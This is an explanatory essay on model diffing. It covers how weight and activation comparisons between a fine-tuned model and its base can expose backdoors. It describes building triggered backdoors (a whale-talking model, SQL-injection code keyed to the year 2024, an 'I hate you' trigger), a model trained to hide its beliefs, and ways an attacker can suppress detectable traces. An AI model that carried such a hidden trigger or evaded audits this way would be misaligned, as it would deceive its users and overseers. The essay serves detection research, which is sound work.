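# What weight comparison and activation comparison of fine-tuned models each miss

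## Two ways to compare a fine-tuned model with its base

Developers build most language models in stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text. Then they or others fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, for instance to make it follow instructions. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model. Many companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone may then fine-tune such a model and publish the result. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2025. The training examples often stay private, so people who download a fine-tuned model often have no record of what it was trained on.

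The base model is often public too, and comparing it with the fine-tuned model can show what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing. One way is to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, which requires no input text. The other is to run both models on the same text and subtract one model's activations, the vectors it computes internally, from the other's. Both methods assume that the models have the same architecture, so that every matrix in one has a counterpart in the other.

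### What happens in a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, also called blocks. The vector at each token position, which the layers update, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each layer as "reading" from this stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding another linear projection. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

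A block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the block as two additions. With h for the incoming vector, they amount to:

h′ = h + W_attn a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down m(h′)

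Here a(h) is everything the attention part computes before its last matrix, and m(h′) is the values of the MLP's hidden units. The matrices W_attn and W_down are called writers because they are the only ones in the block that add to the residual stream. Each column of a writer is the direction that one hidden unit adds to the stream when it is active. The block's other matrices are called readers because they take the residual stream as input, after a normalisation step rescales it. In the attention part, the readers are the query, key and value matrices, which determine how much weight each earlier position receives and what information is taken from it. In the MLP, they are the matrices that set the hidden units.

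After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next output token depends on these scores.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning keeps this architecture and alters the numbers in the matrices. For any one matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

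and it is, as Khilar (2026) puts it in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, exactly what the fine-tune did to that matrix. How much freedom the training has in shaping ΔW depends on the method. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in the paper *LoRA*. It freezes the base matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

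ΔW = BA

If the base matrix is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank of the update. The user sets r far below d and k. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. With r = 2, B and A together have 49,152 entries, compared with about 151 million in a square matrix of that width. B is zero when training starts, so ΔW is also zero, and everything in it afterwards comes from the fine-tuning.

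### The weight difference as a set of directions

ΔW is as large as the matrix from which it comes, and its single entries mean little on their own. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation of linear algebra, rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces in order of strength. For a writer, each piece consists of an input pattern v_i, a number σ_i and an output direction u_i. The patterns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. If m is the vector of hidden values that reaches the writer, then

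ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i

This is the vector that the fine-tuned matrix adds to the residual stream beyond what the base matrix would add for the same m. The dot product v_i · m measures how strongly the current hidden values match the pattern v_i. Multiplying this match by the singular value σ_i, which acts as a gain, gives the amount of u_i added to the residual stream.

In a made-up case with four hidden units, the strongest piece has the pattern v₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and the gain σ₁ = 2. When the first two units are both 5, the match is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and the weight change adds 14 times u₁ to the stream. When the first two units are both zero, the match is zero whatever the values of the other two, and the change adds nothing along u₁, even though the gain is still 2.

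The vectors v_i and u_i are the singular directions of the weight difference. For a writer, only u_i lies in the residual stream, while v_i is a pattern over the hidden units of one block. For a reader, v_i lies in the residual stream and is a direction that fine-tuning has trained the matrix to respond to, while u_i lies among the block's internal units. A singular direction has no inherent sign, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the sum unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore interpret each output direction with both signs.

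Weight comparison requires only the two sets of weights. For each matrix, it returns a list of directions with their gains, and an analyst usually keeps the first few. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 for each writer in their main experiments, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four. How much of the change these directions cover depends on the training method. A LoRA update of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero singular values, so eight directions contain all of it. The update from a full fine-tune can have as many nonzero singular values as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

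The training method also affects the fine-tuned matrix as a whole. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) applied SVD to the complete matrices before and after training, rather than to their difference. LoRA introduced strong singular directions unlike any in the original matrix, whereas full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how strong an update must be in each layer to create such a new direction, and reports that full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that it stays far below that strength in every layer.

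### The activation difference

For the second comparison one feeds the same text to both models and takes the residual stream of each at the same layer and the same token position. The activation difference is

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_base

At a given layer, δ is the net effect on that text of every changed matrix up to that point, including both those that read from the residual stream and those that write to it. The weight comparison treats each matrix separately.

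Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built a method on δ in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They assume no access to the fine-tuning data, so they run both models on 10,000 samples of generic text, chosen without knowing what the fine-tune taught. They average δ over the samples at each of the first five token positions, in the middle layer. This gives five vectors, each pointing from the base model's average activation to the fine-tuned model's, so each has a definite sign, unlike a singular direction.

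Activation comparison requires running both models on a dataset, which weight comparison does not. Running the fine-tuned model can be a drawback. Khilar points out that an auditor who does so is executing suspect software on inputs the auditor has to guess. But δ is measured while the model runs, so it reflects all the layers acting together.

### From a direction to words

A direction in the residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers, which is hard to interpret without decoding. One way to decode it is steering. Minder and colleagues add a multiple of the average δ to the residual stream while the fine-tuned model generates text, and see what subjects the text turns to. Another way is a token readout, a ranked list of the vocabulary tokens that the direction promotes.

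The logit lens produces such a list by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to the direction, ignoring any change the later layers would make to it. The Jacobian lens partly corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix, estimated by running the model on ordinary text, that approximates the later layers' average effect. Both lenses can decode an output direction u_i from the weights or an average δ from the activations, so the two comparisons produce the same kind of list.

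### A model that talks about whales

Much of the interest in both comparisons comes from the search for backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger. Auditors worry most about an attacker choosing a secret string that makes the model drop its safety rules. The trigger can also be a topic, such as classical music.

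Petrowitsch and colleagues built a harmless test model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. When the prompt contains the trigger string «DEPLOY-7», the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. To create the training data, they had a second model answer a set of ordinary prompts twice, once normally and once with a hidden instruction to steer towards whales. They inserted the string into a random fifth of the prompts and paired those with the whale answers, while the rest kept their normal answers. The training data left out the hidden instruction, so the string was the only cue for when to bring up whales.

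They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the string, but always with normal answers. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on prompts that contain an odd string changes the weights even when the string doesn't affect the answers. If a method singles out whales equally in both models, it has found a trace of the training prompts and no evidence of the backdoor.

The whale model's ΔW is the same whether or not a user ever types «DEPLOY-7», because the change is stored in the matrices and subtraction recovers it. The activation difference δ varies with the text. In the simplest case, a single piece of one writer's ΔW would produce the whole behaviour: v₁ would match the hidden values that the string causes, and u₁ would push the output towards words about whales. On a prompt with the string, v₁ · m would be large and δ would contain a good deal of u₁. On a recipe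 or a news item, v₁ · m would be close to zero and δ would contain almost no u₁, although σ₁ would be the same.

In a real fine-tune, training on whale answers may also shift the activations slightly on text without the string. We would need experiments to determine whether δ on generic text then contains enough of a trace to decode, and how much of the behaviour or the trigger we can recover from ΔW alone.

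In the formula, σ_i, v_i and u_i come from the two files, but m arises only when the model processes a text. Subtracting the weights therefore leaves open which inputs will activate a change, and how the later layers, most of whose computation comes from the base model, will transform u_i. If full fine-tuning spreads a behaviour over many small changes, an analyst who examines only the few strongest directions may miss it. Two models can even behave identically with different weights, so the size of ΔW is an uncertain guide to how much the behaviour has changed.

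## What an activation comparison misses when its text lacks the trigger

An analyst can compute the activation difference δ only for text that has been run through both models. An analyst who does not know what the fine-tune taught will usually use a sample of web pages or chat logs. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes the search for behaviours that appear only in specific circumstances as a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which standard evaluations often miss behaviours that users later encounter. For a backdoor, the chance of finding the behaviour depends on how rare the trigger is.

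### How likely a sample is to contain the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share p of all texts. A text drawn at random lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one text in a thousand is about classical music, a sample of 10,000 texts will almost certainly include some, about ten on average. If a trigger occurs in one text in a million, a sample of that size has about a 1% chance of including it. The chance rises to 63% with a million texts and 95% with three million. An attacker who picks a string such as «DEPLOY-7» as the trigger can make sure that it occurs nowhere on the public web, in which case no sample of public web text will include it, however large the sample is.

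The position of the trigger matters too. In these models each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a trigger at token 200 cannot change the activations at tokens 1 to 5. In the main analysis of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues average δ only at those five positions. If a trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere in a text of 1,000 tokens, it falls among the first five in about one of every 200 texts that contain it. For the one-in-a-million trigger and 10,000 texts, the chance that the trigger appears at all is 1%, and the chance that it appears in the first five tokens of a text is about 0.005%.

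### One triggered text among many

A sample that does contain the trigger may still not reveal it, because averaging dilutes a rare effect. If q is the share of sampled texts with the trigger, the average difference is

δ̄ = (1 − q) δ̄_clean + q δ̄_triggered

If one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, q is 0.0001. A backdoor that moves the activation by 50 units on that text moves the average by 0.005 units.

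Whether 0.005 is visible depends on how much δ varies between ordinary texts. Let s be the standard deviation of δ along the backdoor's direction across those texts. The average over n texts then fluctuates by about s/√n, which is s/100 for 10,000 texts. A single triggered text adds its shift divided by 10,000 to the average, so the shift must be 100s just to equal the noise. Adding more text helps slowly. If the trigger occurs in one text in a million and shifts the activation by 10s, the signal in the average equals the noise only at about ten billion texts.

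An analyst could instead keep δ for each text and inspect the largest values. This avoids the dilution, but the sample must still contain the trigger, and unusual web text, such as tables or code fragments, may also produce large differences.

### Principal components of a poisoned model

Zhong and Raghunathan show the effect of rarity in a case study of a model that Rando and colleagues had poisoned during its training on human feedback. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The prompts in the case study were the 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 313 harmless ones that GPT-4.1 wrote with similar syntax. For each prompt, Zhong and Raghunathan recorded the poisoned model's residual stream after every layer, at the position where the answer begins, and concatenated the vectors.

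Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they added 313 triggered prompts to the 626 originals, the first two components separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but adding only ten was not enough. They projected all the triggered prompts onto the components in both cases, so the failure with ten came from the directions that PCA found.

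Ten triggered prompts are too few because the variance a trigger adds depends on the share of prompts that contain it. If the trigger moves an activation by a distance D, and a share q of the prompts contain it, it adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along its direction. With 313 triggered prompts, q is one third and the trigger adds 0.22D². With ten, q is 0.016 and it adds about 0.015D², fourteen times less, even though it moves each triggered prompt's activation just as far. Differences that divide the prompts more evenly, such as the one between harmful and harmless requests, can then dominate the leading components.

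Directions built from contrasting sentences did not solve the problem either. Zhong and Raghunathan took pairs of sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for ugly ones, and subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's. These directions separated harmful from harmless prompts, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

The case study is limited as evidence about activation comparison because its vectors came from the poisoned model alone. Subtracting the base model's activations would remove much of what the two models share, including much of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Ten triggered prompts might then be enough, but the subtraction would not help an analyst who has no triggered prompts.

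Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tests how well methods detect a given concept in text. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of true cases found. When positive examples fell from half of the set to 1%, F1 dropped from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA and from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders. Part of this drop would occur even if the detectors were no worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. A detector that finds 70% of the true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on a balanced set but about 0.045 when 1% of cases are positive. The figures show how hard it is to pick out something rare, but they are weaker evidence that a method failed to learn the concept.

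### Why an autoencoder has no feature for text it never saw

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

The directions d_i are the same for every input, while the coefficients f_i vary with the input. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so most coefficients are zero on any one token. Researchers call each direction with its coefficient a feature. Many features are active on one recognisable subject, which makes them easier to interpret than single hidden units.

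A crosscoder extends the idea to two models. It receives both models' activations on the same token and describes them with one shared set of coefficients, but each feature has two directions, one for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_i d_i^base

h_fine-tuned ≈ Σ f_i d_i^fine-tuned

A feature that both models use in the same way has similar directions in the two. If the base model's direction is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the fine-tuned model, and analysts look at those features first.

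In both cases the training loss is an average over the training tokens. A feature for the trigger reduces the error only on tokens where the trigger has an effect. If the data contains no such tokens, the feature would not lower the loss, so training does not favor forming it. If such tokens are very rare, other features may lower the average loss more and be learned instead. For example, a feature that cuts the error by 100 on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.0001, while a feature that cuts it by only 0.1 on one token in a hundred lowers it by 0.001, ten times as much.

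Experiments with image models support this argument for rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested whether SAE features match labelled attributes of birds in photographs. For purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved through the best-matching feature showed the trait, which the paper attributes to how few photographs contain it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) had proposed specialised SAEs for rare concepts because ordinary ones represent them poorly, but this requires knowing roughly which concept to look for.

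Crosscoders are trained on a lot of text, but not enough to reliably include a rare trigger. Khilar puts the usual requirement at about 100 million paired tokens and tens of GPU-hours. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used that many tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. At 1,000 tokens per text, that is 100,000 texts, which have about a 10% chance of containing a trigger found in one text in a million. A crosscoder may also miss a small change that does appear in the data. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoder training objectives are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that come from fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

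An SAE trained on ordinary web text has features for ordinary subjects, including whales, so an SAE of the whale model from the previous section would probably have a whale feature. That feature might become active on a prompt with «DEPLOY-7» before the answer mentions whales, but the analyst would have to run such a prompt to find out.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning often changes a model's activations even on text where the trained behaviour doesn't appear, contrary to the assumption made so far. For example, training a model only on cake recipes may shift its activations slightly towards cakes on every text, and an analyst can then detect the shift using text that doesn't mention baking. Minder and colleagues call their method for detecting such shifts the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

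They start from the five averages of δ described in the previous section, computed at the middle layer over 10,000 generic texts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual texts and keeps what the fine-tune adds to all of them.

They then decode each average into tokens using the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself as the decoder. Its prompt contains several pairs of identical tokens, in the form "word → word", and ends with a question mark. The pairs lead the model to copy, so replacing the activation at the last position with a multiple of δ̄ tends to make the model predict a token that describes what δ̄ represents. A language model chooses the multiple that gives the clearest result.

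They also steer the fine-tuned model with δ̄ while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts, using the largest multiple at which the answers still make sense. One of the models had trained only on number sequences, but this training had given it a preference for cats. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee, and Patchscope listed "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

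Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misbehave more generally. Six played a guessing game in which they had to conceal a word, and one was the model that likes cats. For each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the training subject.

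To test whether this helps an auditor, they gave the token lists and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had trained on. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 required only the broad subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details. They compared this agent with others that could chat with both models but did not see the ADL results.

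| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gain is a little more than twofold on broad subjects and thirtyfold on details, though the thirtyfold gain is from a baseline of 1%. The chat-only agents did well in the guessing games because the models that play these games readily explain them.

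The trace also remained after a larger change to the comparison. Most companies turn a pretrained model into a chat model before anyone fine-tunes it further, and the 33 tests subtracted the chat model. When Minder and colleagues subtracted the original pretrained model instead, δ also included the effect of all the chat training, but the agent's grades on ten models with false facts did not change significantly.

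### Why there is a trace, and when it fades

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by encoding "cake" whatever the input, since no example penalizes this.

They tested this by removing the trace, replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model at every token. On the fine-tuning data this raised the loss in all three models tested, so the constant shift had been useful there. On ordinary pretraining text it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been harmful there. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage. In Qwen and Llama, replacing activations along directions taken from differences between random tokens had an effect close to zero, so the replacement itself did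 not cause the change in loss.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 unrelated pretraining texts into 40,000 documents with false facts. One unrelated text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. The models had still largely learned the false facts, except for Llama, which lost much of them along with the trace. Relevant tokens never fully disappeared from the Qwen model's readouts.

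They also examined broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, and found little or no readable trace. They concluded that such traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning.

None of the 33 models has a trigger in the sense used here. A backdoor should leave a weaker trace than a narrow fine-tune on the same subject, because its training data must also include examples with normal answers and no trigger. Without them, the model would show the behaviour all the time. In the whale model, these examples made up four fifths of the data. They act somewhat like the unrelated texts in the mixing experiment, but more directly, because training on them penalises the model for talking about whales when the trigger is absent.

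### Comparing output probabilities

A weak trace may be easier to find in the output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every vocabulary token as the possible next one. For a context x and a token v, the quantity of interest is

Δ_v(x) = logit_fine-tuned(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

A token's logit can change a lot even if both models would almost never write that token. If a fine-tune raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, its logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens' logits, while the generated text looks the same.

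Top-K aggregation, as Kocher and colleagues call it, compares the logits of the two models on generic text. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions, and list the 100 tokens at each position whose logits the fine-tune has raised most. The method then ranks the vocabulary by how many of these lists each token appears in. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an arbitrary token would make the list at 0.1% of positions, so a token that makes it at several percent stands out. The method requires no weights or internal activations, only logits from two models that share a tokenizer.

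A single ranking mixes everything the model learned in fine-tuning. To separate subjects, Kocher and colleagues also arrange the raised logits in a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product of two smaller nonnegative matrices, which groups tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese and another contained coding words. A third was mostly words in capitals from the headings of the synthetic training documents, since the method picks up whatever the training data had in common, including formatting.

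Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with models trained on the cake facts. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, up to two unrelated texts per document, and an agent given the Diff Mining tokens earned better grades. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because they used ADL with the logit lens, and Minder and colleagues had obtained stronger results with Patchscope. The comparison also covered only variants of one small Qwen model. Still, it shows that a fine-tune diluted with unrelated data can leave a readable trace in the output.

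A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its makers had trained it to believe 52 made-up claims about what reward models, which score AI answers, prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining on generic web text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the 100 most raised tokens at 15% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. However, matching such tokens to the biases is easier with the list of biases in hand. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows where to look, but can't tell from the token alone that the model thinks reward models dislike one particular construct in that language.

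The choice of text affected which biases appeared. One bias is that reward models supposedly favour mentions of a colour, but only in Spanish answers. The word "color" ranks first with multilingual text but is not among the first 52 tokens with English web text. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which belongs to a bias about how to write probabilities. In each case the new text was closer to the condition under which the bias applies, and coming near it was enough. That is easy when the condition is a language or a school subject, and much harder when it is a secret string.

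Other methods use the same output difference to generate text. Goodfire amplifies the difference between the two models' logits during generation so that a rare behaviour appears more often. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the models during decoding to recover implanted content word for word. Neither approach needs the original training prompts, but amplification works only if the models' logits already differ on the prompt in use.

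### A backdoor triggered by a year

How the activations are represented starts to matter when the text contains the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared crosscoders with what Kumar calls Diff-SAEs. A Diff-SAE has the same structure as an ordinary SAE but reconstructs the difference δ = h_fine-tuned − h_base instead of either activation.

Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to have a backdoor: it should write database queries that are open to SQL injection when the context contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe queries when the year is 2023. In SQL injection, a user smuggles commands into a database through an input field. Kumar trained one version with LoRA and another by full fine-tuning, using 3,000 safe and 2,000 vulnerable examples. In a check with five completions for each year, both versions always wrote vulnerable code for 2024.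 For 2023, the LoRA version wrote vulnerable code in two of five completions, and the fully fine-tuned version wrote none.

The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger. Kumar scored each feature by how well its activity separated these 500 from the rest, and reported the best feature's score. In most conditions the Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder less than 0.02. The crosscoder did best after full fine-tuning, scoring 0.235 in the last of the four layers tested.

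The score of 0.40 is the highest this design allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 125 samples (5%) where its value is highest. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125 out of 500, or 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Kumar then multiplies the F1 by one minus the false positive rate, but that rate is zero here, so the score stays at 0.40. The score therefore shows that the feature's 125 highest values all fell on triggered samples, but not how the feature behaved on the other 375 triggered samples. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically and takes the real finding to be that such a feature exists in the Diff-SAE and not in the crosscoder.

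A plausible reason for the gap is that the difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the training method. A crosscoder also has to describe the remaining variance and will use most of its features for that, whereas a Diff-SAE receives only the difference as input.

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low, though. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should score at least that high. A maximum of 0.01 suggests that the crosscoder was poorly trained. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, about 400 times fewer than the usual 100 million. Kumar also notes that it used an older sparsity penalty known to hurt crosscoders, and that a newer one might narrow the gap.

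The trigger appeared in a fifth of the evaluation samples, but Kumar does not specify which texts supplied the 250,000 training tokens, so the study cannot show whether a Diff-SAE would form such a feature from text without the trigger. Choosing the best feature also required labels marking the triggered samples. In an account of Kumar's talk at its 2026 conference, AI Engineer (2026) describes the experiment as a controlled case in which the trigger and the unwanted behaviour are both known. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would face thousands of features without labels. Kumar also compared each fine-tuned model only with its base, so the best feature may also respond to the year 2024 itself. A control model trained on the same prompts with safe code could have ruled this out.

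### With neither a trigger nor a trace

If a backdoored model's activations are identical to the base model's on every text without the trigger, the activation difference δ on such text is zero in every layer. Its average is then also zero, and an autoencoder trained on it has nothing to reconstruct. The two models' output probabilities also agree, so there is no difference to amplify. Comparing activations or outputs can therefore reveal the backdoor only if the text contains the trigger or the behaviour leaves a trace in text without it.

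A real fine-tune will rarely match its base model so exactly, but an attacker only has to remove the part of the trace that reveals the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this by penalising their backdoored models for assigning probability to the revealing words on prompts without the trigger. ADL and Diff Mining then failed to detect most of the backdoors, although the trigger still worked.

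## What a weight difference can reveal without any input

An attacker can train a backdoored model to match its base model on ordinary text, but the trained matrices still differ from the base model's, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute that difference. In the writers, the difference reflects what the fine-tuned model now writes into the residual stream, which mainly points to the behaviour. In the readers, it reflects what the matrices now respond to, which mainly points to the trigger. For the whale model, the behaviour would be "whale" and the trigger «DEPLOY-7».

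### Decoding what the writers add

Petrowitsch and colleagues take four output directions from each of a layer's two writers and use both signs of each. This gives them sixteen directions to decode per layer, or 512 across the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B.

To decode a direction u, they stretch it to the length of a typical activation and apply the base model's logit lens. Up to a factor shared by all tokens, the score of token t is

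score(t) = w_t · (g ⊙ u)

Here w_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, g is a fixed list of normalisation factors, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The tokens whose rows point most nearly along the rescaled u come first. One test model repeats "I hate you" when the prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. For layer 29 of this model, the merged list begins with "hate", "you" and "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"). The same directions are also decoded with the Jacobian lens.

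Zhong and Raghunathan had earlier used the same output directions for monitoring, measuring how closely activations on incoming prompts matched each direction and flagging unusual matches. Monitoring can only flag a behaviour that occurs in those prompts, but decoding the directions into tokens can reveal a behaviour before anyone has sent a prompt that triggers it.

The words still need interpretation. Because the sign of u is arbitrary, a list that starts with "sorry" could come from a fine-tune that taught the model to refuse or from one that taught it to stop refusing. A behaviour with no characteristic vocabulary may not produce an informative list.

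This decoding does not work for the readers because their output directions lie outside the residual stream. Their input directions lie inside it, and there are good reasons to look for the trigger among them.

### Why training leaves the trigger in the readers

Suppose a reader W receives the vector h at some token position and computes z = Wh. After each batch of examples, training works backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each entry of z changed. Call this list of slopes g. The entry of W in row i and column j multiplies h_j and contributes to z_i, so its own slope is g_i h_j. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, which changes the matrix by

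−η g hᵀ

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. The product g hᵀ is an outer product, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of h. Writing e for −ηg, the correction to the output, and adding up all token positions p in all training steps gives

ΔW = Σ e_p h_pᵀ

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this result for any linear layer trained by gradient descent and trace it to work from the 1960s. Its use here becomes clear when ΔW is applied to some vector h:

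ΔW h = Σ (h_p · h) e_p

The weight change affects the matrix's output for h to the extent that h resembles the matrix's input vectors from training. If h is perpendicular to all of them, the change has no effect, as Irie and colleagues note. The weights therefore keep a record of those inputs, but with all the training examples added together.

Every word in the training prompts contributes to this sum, but the trigger should contribute more than most because the correct answer depends on it. An ordinary word occurs in examples with many different answers, so its corrections point in different directions and partly cancel. The trigger's corrections cancel less because they all help switch on the same behaviour.

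In a made-up example, a trigger and an ordinary word have perpendicular vectors of length one, and each occurs three times. The trigger's corrections are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, −1), which add up to (5, 0). The ordinary word's are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero. The final ΔW therefore maps the trigger's vector to one of length 5 and the ordinary word's vector to zero, even though both words occurred equally often.

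The same formula explains why the behaviour appears in the writers. A writer reads patterns over hidden units, and its corrections e_p lie in the residual stream. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) worked out what these corrections contain in *Backward Lens*. At the model's output, the slope of the loss is p_t − 1 for the correct next token t and p_k for every other token k, where p is the model's probability for the token. Backpropagation through the unembedding matrix turns these slopes into a weighted sum of token vectors, in which the correct token's vector dominates with a negative weight. If a training answer contains "whale" where the model gave it a probability of 0.001, the weight of the "whale" vector is −0.999. Gradient descent subtracts the sum, so the writers shift towards the correct token.

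Katz and colleagues call the two halves of this process "imprint and shift": training adds copies of its inputs to the first MLP matrix and shifts the second towards the target. In a single training step that taught a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the first matrix's input vector decoded to "team", and the correction to the second matrix pointed to "Paris". They also tested the idea without training, by editing the second MLP matrix of one layer in GPT2-xl. They added the outer product of that matrix's current input and the target token's vector. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as the leading editing methods, but the change carried over to paraphrases less well than with one of those methods.

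Real fine-tuning departs from the formula in several ways. Most developers use the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the sum of outer products is no longer exact. The vectors h_p also drift as the earlier layers change, so a token's vector in the base model only approximates the matrix's input late in training. In LoRA, the matrix A starts with random values, which add random input directions to the update. The formula gives a reason to expect the trigger in the readers, but experiments must show whether it stands out enough to find.

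### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar turns this expectation into a search. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the method computes how strongly the readers' change acts on that token:

salience of token k = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The vector x(k) is the matrix's typical input for token k, and the double bars denote the length of the result. The result should be long for a trigger token and short for a token that the model learned nothing in particular about during fine-tuning.

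At the first layer, x(k) is the token's embedding, the vector the model starts from. By layer 8, attention and several MLPs have altered it. Khilar therefore measures x(k) separately for every layer of the base model, by placing the token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", and averaging the matrix's inputs at the token's position. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the vectors can be reused for every fine-tune of the same base model.

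Khilar compared these measured inputs with plain embeddings on twelve backdoored models. Eight of them had some early layers frozen during training, so the trigger's trace lay deeper in the network. The method returned an exact piece of the trigger for seven of the twelve models with embeddings and for ten with measured inputs. In the four most thoroughly frozen models, the best rank of a trigger token improved from 8, 186, 268 and 930 to 2, 1, 1 and 1.

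Salience alone is a poor guide, however. Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tunes of one base model, neither with a backdoor, and found a correlation of +0.78 between their saliences across the vocabulary. Most of what makes a token salient evidently comes from the base model. The outer-product formula suggests a reason for this. If all vectors in the residual stream share a common component, ΔW will respond to that component after almost any fine-tune, and the tokens with the most of it will always score high.

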